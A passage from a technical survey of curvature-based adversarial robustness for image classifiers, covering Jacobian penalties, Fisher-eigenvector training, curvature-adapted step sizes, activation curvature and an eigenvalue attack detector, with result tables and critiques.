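| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

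The penalty alone produced most of the robustness that adversarial training did, which is good evidence that reducing curvature helps. Adversarial training was still 4 to 7 points better, so it must do something more. A network with low curvature can still have a large gradient, which the penalty does not restrict. These accuracies are upper limits, because an attack stronger than 20-step PGD could lower them.

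A penalty at the training images does not limit curvature elsewhere. Entesari and colleagues instead train on their curvature bound for the whole network. One version of their loss rewards a large certified radius r, for example through a term proportional to exp(−r) for every correctly classified image. Another version takes less computation and penalises the curvature bound directly. If every layer has a slope of at most 1, the bound is the sum of the layers' curvatures, which is easy to compute during training.

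### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Ordinary adversarial training runs PGD on each training image and updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. It computes no eigenvalues, but Roth and colleagues prove that one version of it is equivalent to penalising σ, the largest singular value of the logit Jacobian J at each training image.

The proof uses their result from the section on computation that PGD on the change in the logits becomes power iteration on JᵀJ when the steps are very large and the ball lies inside one linear piece. The attack then ends at εv₁, where v₁ is the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ, and the logits move by exactly εσ. Training the network to keep this movement small therefore amounts to penalising σ. The theorem also covers other budgets and other measures of the output change, with the corresponding operator norm replacing σ.

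The penalty can take the form ½λε²σ² or ½λ‖f(x + εv₁) − f(x)‖², where λ sets its strength and f gives the logits. Roth and colleagues found the second form slightly more stable numerically. Both take about as much computation as PGD training.

An older method that needs less computation penalises the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, because the product of these values is an upper bound on σ. That bound can be very loose. For example, if two linear layers have the weight matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), the largest singular value of each is 10, so the bound is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged. Roth and colleagues add that a bound for all inputs mostly reflects the regions between classes, where even an ideal classifier has to change quickly. A penalty at the training images instead constrains the classifier near the data.

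The equivalence does not extend exactly to standard adversarial training. Cross-entropy with a label has the logit gradient p − y, which steers the attack towards raising the logits of particular wrong classes, so the perturbation may not converge to v₁. At common budgets, the L2 ball also spans many of the network's linear pieces. The evidence for realistic networks is experimental. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations aligned with the leading singular vectors, that adversarial training reduced the singular values, and that both adversarial training and the explicit penalty made networks more linear around the data.

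The theorem explains why adversarial training should lower σ. But a network with a low σ is not necessarily robust, because σ, like λ_max, depends on the scale of the logits.

### Training on Fisher eigenvectors

In 2026, Wei and colleagues used the Fisher eigenvector to generate training images. For each image, their program computes v₁ exactly with the K × K shortcut, replaces each entry with its sign, multiplies by 8/255 and adds the result to the image. The network then trains on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images with ordinary cross-entropy. They also tested a simpler method that takes several gradient-sign steps to increase the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence.

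The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack had an L2 budget of 0.5. TRADES is an established training method that penalises the KL divergence between clean and perturbed predictions.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Median λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.87% | 62.37% | 0.144 |
| TRADES | 80.72% | 64.93% | 0.301 |
| Gradient steps on the combined loss | 81.90% | 70.15% | 0.113 |
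| Signs of the Fisher eigenvector | 82.69% | 70.47% | 0.029 |

The eigenvector method beat PGD training by 8 points under attack and also had the highest clean accuracy. For comparison, the 20 RobustBench models in the first section averaged 76.36% at this budget, though their architectures and training differed.

The last column does not support λ_max as the explanation. TRADES had twice the median λ_max of PGD training but was more accurate under attack. The eigenvector method had a quarter of the λ_max of the simpler method, but the two differed by at most 0.3 points. Since λ_max also falls when a network becomes more confident, the eigenvector method's low value may partly reflect confidence.

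Other tests favoured the simpler method. Under ten iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, it kept 60.33% accuracy and the eigenvector method kept 55.25%. Both accuracies are lower than under AutoAttack, which is odd for such a short attack. The likely explanation is that the attack's perturbations may be longer than 0.5, since Wei and colleagues list no length limit among its settings.

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the simpler method was again slightly better for all three networks. With ResNet-18, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 24.30%, compared with 23.20% for the eigenvector method. The differences for the two deeper networks were 0.1 and 0.6 points. Wei and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

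Their algorithm also departs from their theory by applying only the signs of v₁'s entries, as one would for a cap on each value, even though they derive v₁ as the best perturbation under an L2 budget. If the entries of v₁ are roughly normally distributed, the sign vector achieves at least 2/π ≈ 64% of the quadratic gain of an L2-optimal perturbation of the same length. The sign vector is generally not the best perturbation under a cap on each value either, since finding that one is NP-hard.

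The algorithm also does not test which sign of v₁ raises the loss, and this could matter more. In the small two-class classifier with ε = 0.1, one sign raises the loss by 0.074 and the other lowers it by 0.048. Choosing the sign at random would raise the loss by only 0.013 on average, and about half of the "adversarial" images would be easier to classify than the originals. A sign test might improve the published results.

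It is also unclear whether the method's results depend on using the eigenvector. The obvious control would keep the rest of the procedure but use the signs of the loss gradient instead, since the gradient and the eigenvector nearly coincide when a network is confident. Wei and colleagues compare their method with many others, but their tables do not include this control.

### Step sizes from curvature

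One-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single step used in training but its accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero. *SORA* links this failure to the fixed length of the training step. In one collapsed network trained with steps of 8/255, accuracy was high when the step was 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The loss had become strongly curved between the original image and the end of the training step.

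The method therefore adapts the step to the curvature. It works with a cap on each value, so the step is αp, where p holds the signs of the gradient g. Along this line, the quadratic model is

α‖g‖₁ + ½α²pᵀHp,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. If pᵀHp is positive or zero, the model keeps rising and the largest permitted step is best. If it is negative, the model peaks at α = ‖g‖₁/(−pᵀHp).

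No Hessian product is necessary. After a trial step α₀, the gradient is g′ ≈ g + α₀Hp, and substituting this gives the peak as

α* = α₀/(1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁).

If g = (0.6, 0.8) and H = diag(−4, −1), a trial step of 0.1 changes the gradient to (0.2, 0.7). The ratio is then 0.9/1.4 = 0.643, which gives α* = 0.28, the exact peak. If H = diag(4, 1) instead, the ratio is above 1 and the formula gives the largest step.

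Only downward curvature shortens the step, so the method responds to the opposite end of the spectrum from λ_max. Obtaining the gradient g′ takes almost no extra computation, because the weight update already runs a backward pass at the perturbed image. In practice, *SORA* uses a running average of the ratio over earlier batches and a fixed numerator of 0.02, then draws a separate step between 0 and α* for each input value. The formula therefore guides the scale of the steps but does not give an exact solution for each image.

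The cosine similarity between the same two gradients provides an early warning, because it falls when the gradient starts to change direction between the two points. In one training run, it began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step and multi-step attacks visibly separated. But the similarity does not measure λ_max. If g points along v₁, a step along g changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so the similarity stays at 1 however large λ_max is.

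The benefit depended on the dataset. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, a network trained with *SORA* kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack with a cap of 8/255. Two earlier one-step methods, N-FGSM and AAER, kept about 1.9% each. On ImageNet-100, *SORA* kept 18.56%, N-FGSM 15.52% and AAER 17.18%.

An ablation on PathMNIST supports using curvature to set the step size. Without the computed step size, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random choice of steps hardly changed it. On CIFAR-10, however, the formula selected the maximum step almost throughout training, so the curvature estimate had little effect.

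### Curvature of the activation functions

The network's architecture also affects curvature. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* varies the activation function and keeps the training method fixed. One family it studies is softplus, ln(1 + exp(ax))/a, whose second derivative is at most a/4. Softplus is almost linear near zero when a is small and approaches ReLU as a grows.

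Accuracy under attack was highest when the activation function's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. This held for two network sizes, three adversarial training methods, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best activation function reached 54.79% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations capped at 8/255, compared with 51.37% for ReLU and 48.08% for Swish. Swish has a maximum second derivative of 0.5, so less curvature does not always improve accuracy under attack.

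The 2026 study explains the optimum as a balance between too little curvature, which limits what the network can represent, and too much, which makes the loss sharper. But its sharpness measurements use the Hessian with respect to the weights, not the input, and come from networks without adversarial training, so they do not show what happened to λ_max of the input Hessian. Each setting also had only one adversarial training run.

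The range from 4 to 10 depends on the scale of the signals inside the network. A softplus with a = 28 has a maximum second derivative of 7, and one with a = 1 has a maximum of 0.25. Replacing the first with the second leaves the network's function unchanged if the incoming weights and biases are multiplied by 28 and the outgoing weights are divided by 28. The activation's second derivative therefore cannot determine the input curvature by itself. It probably matters through the starting weights and the course of training, and the best range may differ for networks that scale their signals differently.

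An earlier study, *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), found that low-curvature activations largely prevented robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images declines as training continues. The two results are compatible because an activation function can limit this decline and still give a lower peak accuracy.

### Detecting attacks from the eigenvalues

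Zhao and colleagues noticed in 2018 that adversarial images tend to have larger Fisher eigenvalues than ordinary ones. They trained a separate random forest classifier to recognise attacks using the 20 largest eigenvalues. Adversarial images formed one class in its training data, and ordinary and randomly perturbed images formed the other.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes, so at most nine Fisher eigenvalues are nonzero, and at least 11 of these 20 features are only rounding error.

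The table gives the detector's AUC in percent, which is the probability that it scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. The comparison method combines two earlier signals, the density of similar training images and the network's uncertainty.

| Attack | MNIST, eigenvalues | MNIST, comparison | CIFAR-10, eigenvalues | CIFAR-10, comparison |
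|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 96.11 | 82.43 | 80.18 | 76.40 |
| One step towards a chosen class | 98.47 | 95.78 | 93.68 | 94.45 |
| Optimisation | 95.67 | 95.35 | 99.45 | 93.77 |
| Iterated gradient steps | 99.10 | 98.81 | 99.43 | 98.90 |
| Eigenvector attack | 93.13 | 85.97 | 98.01 | 93.54 |

The eigenvalues were better in nine of the ten comparisons. They also generalised across attacks. When Zhao and colleagues trained the detector on one attack and tested it on another, the AUC on MNIST stayed between 89% and 99%.

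A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 5% of ordinary inputs, about 98% of the inputs it flags will be ordinary.

The detector may work mainly because many attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where the network's confidence is low. The small two-class classifier shows how low confidence raises λ_max and how an attacker can reverse the increase.

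| Length of the step towards the boundary | Predicted class | Probability of that class | λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 2.62 |
| 0.4 | boundary | 0.50 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.62 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

A detector that looks for large eigenvalues catches an attack that stops at a length near 0.4. At 0.8 the eigenvalue is back to its original value, and at 1.2 it is lower than before the attack. In this example the detector doubles the length that the attacker needs but does not prevent the attack. In a deep network the slope changes along the perturbation, so the extra length could be larger or smaller.

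Zhao and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade their detector, and none of the five attacks in the table takes it into account. They cite two 2017 papers by Carlini and Wagner, one of which bypassed ten detection methods, and note that a modified attack objective can get past earlier detectors. The mechanisms they list for those detectors include both signals used by the comparison method in the table. These results are a strong reason to expect that an eigenvalue detector can be bypassed too, but they come from tests of other detectors.

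Such an attack would maximise the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, minus a penalty proportional to the amount by which λ_max exceeds its usual range. The attacker does not need a gradient from the random forest, which has no useful one, because the eigenvalues themselves vary with the image and take little computation to obtain from the K × K matrix. A fair test would count an attack as successful only if the perturbation stays within ε, the network misclassifies the image and the detector does not flag it.
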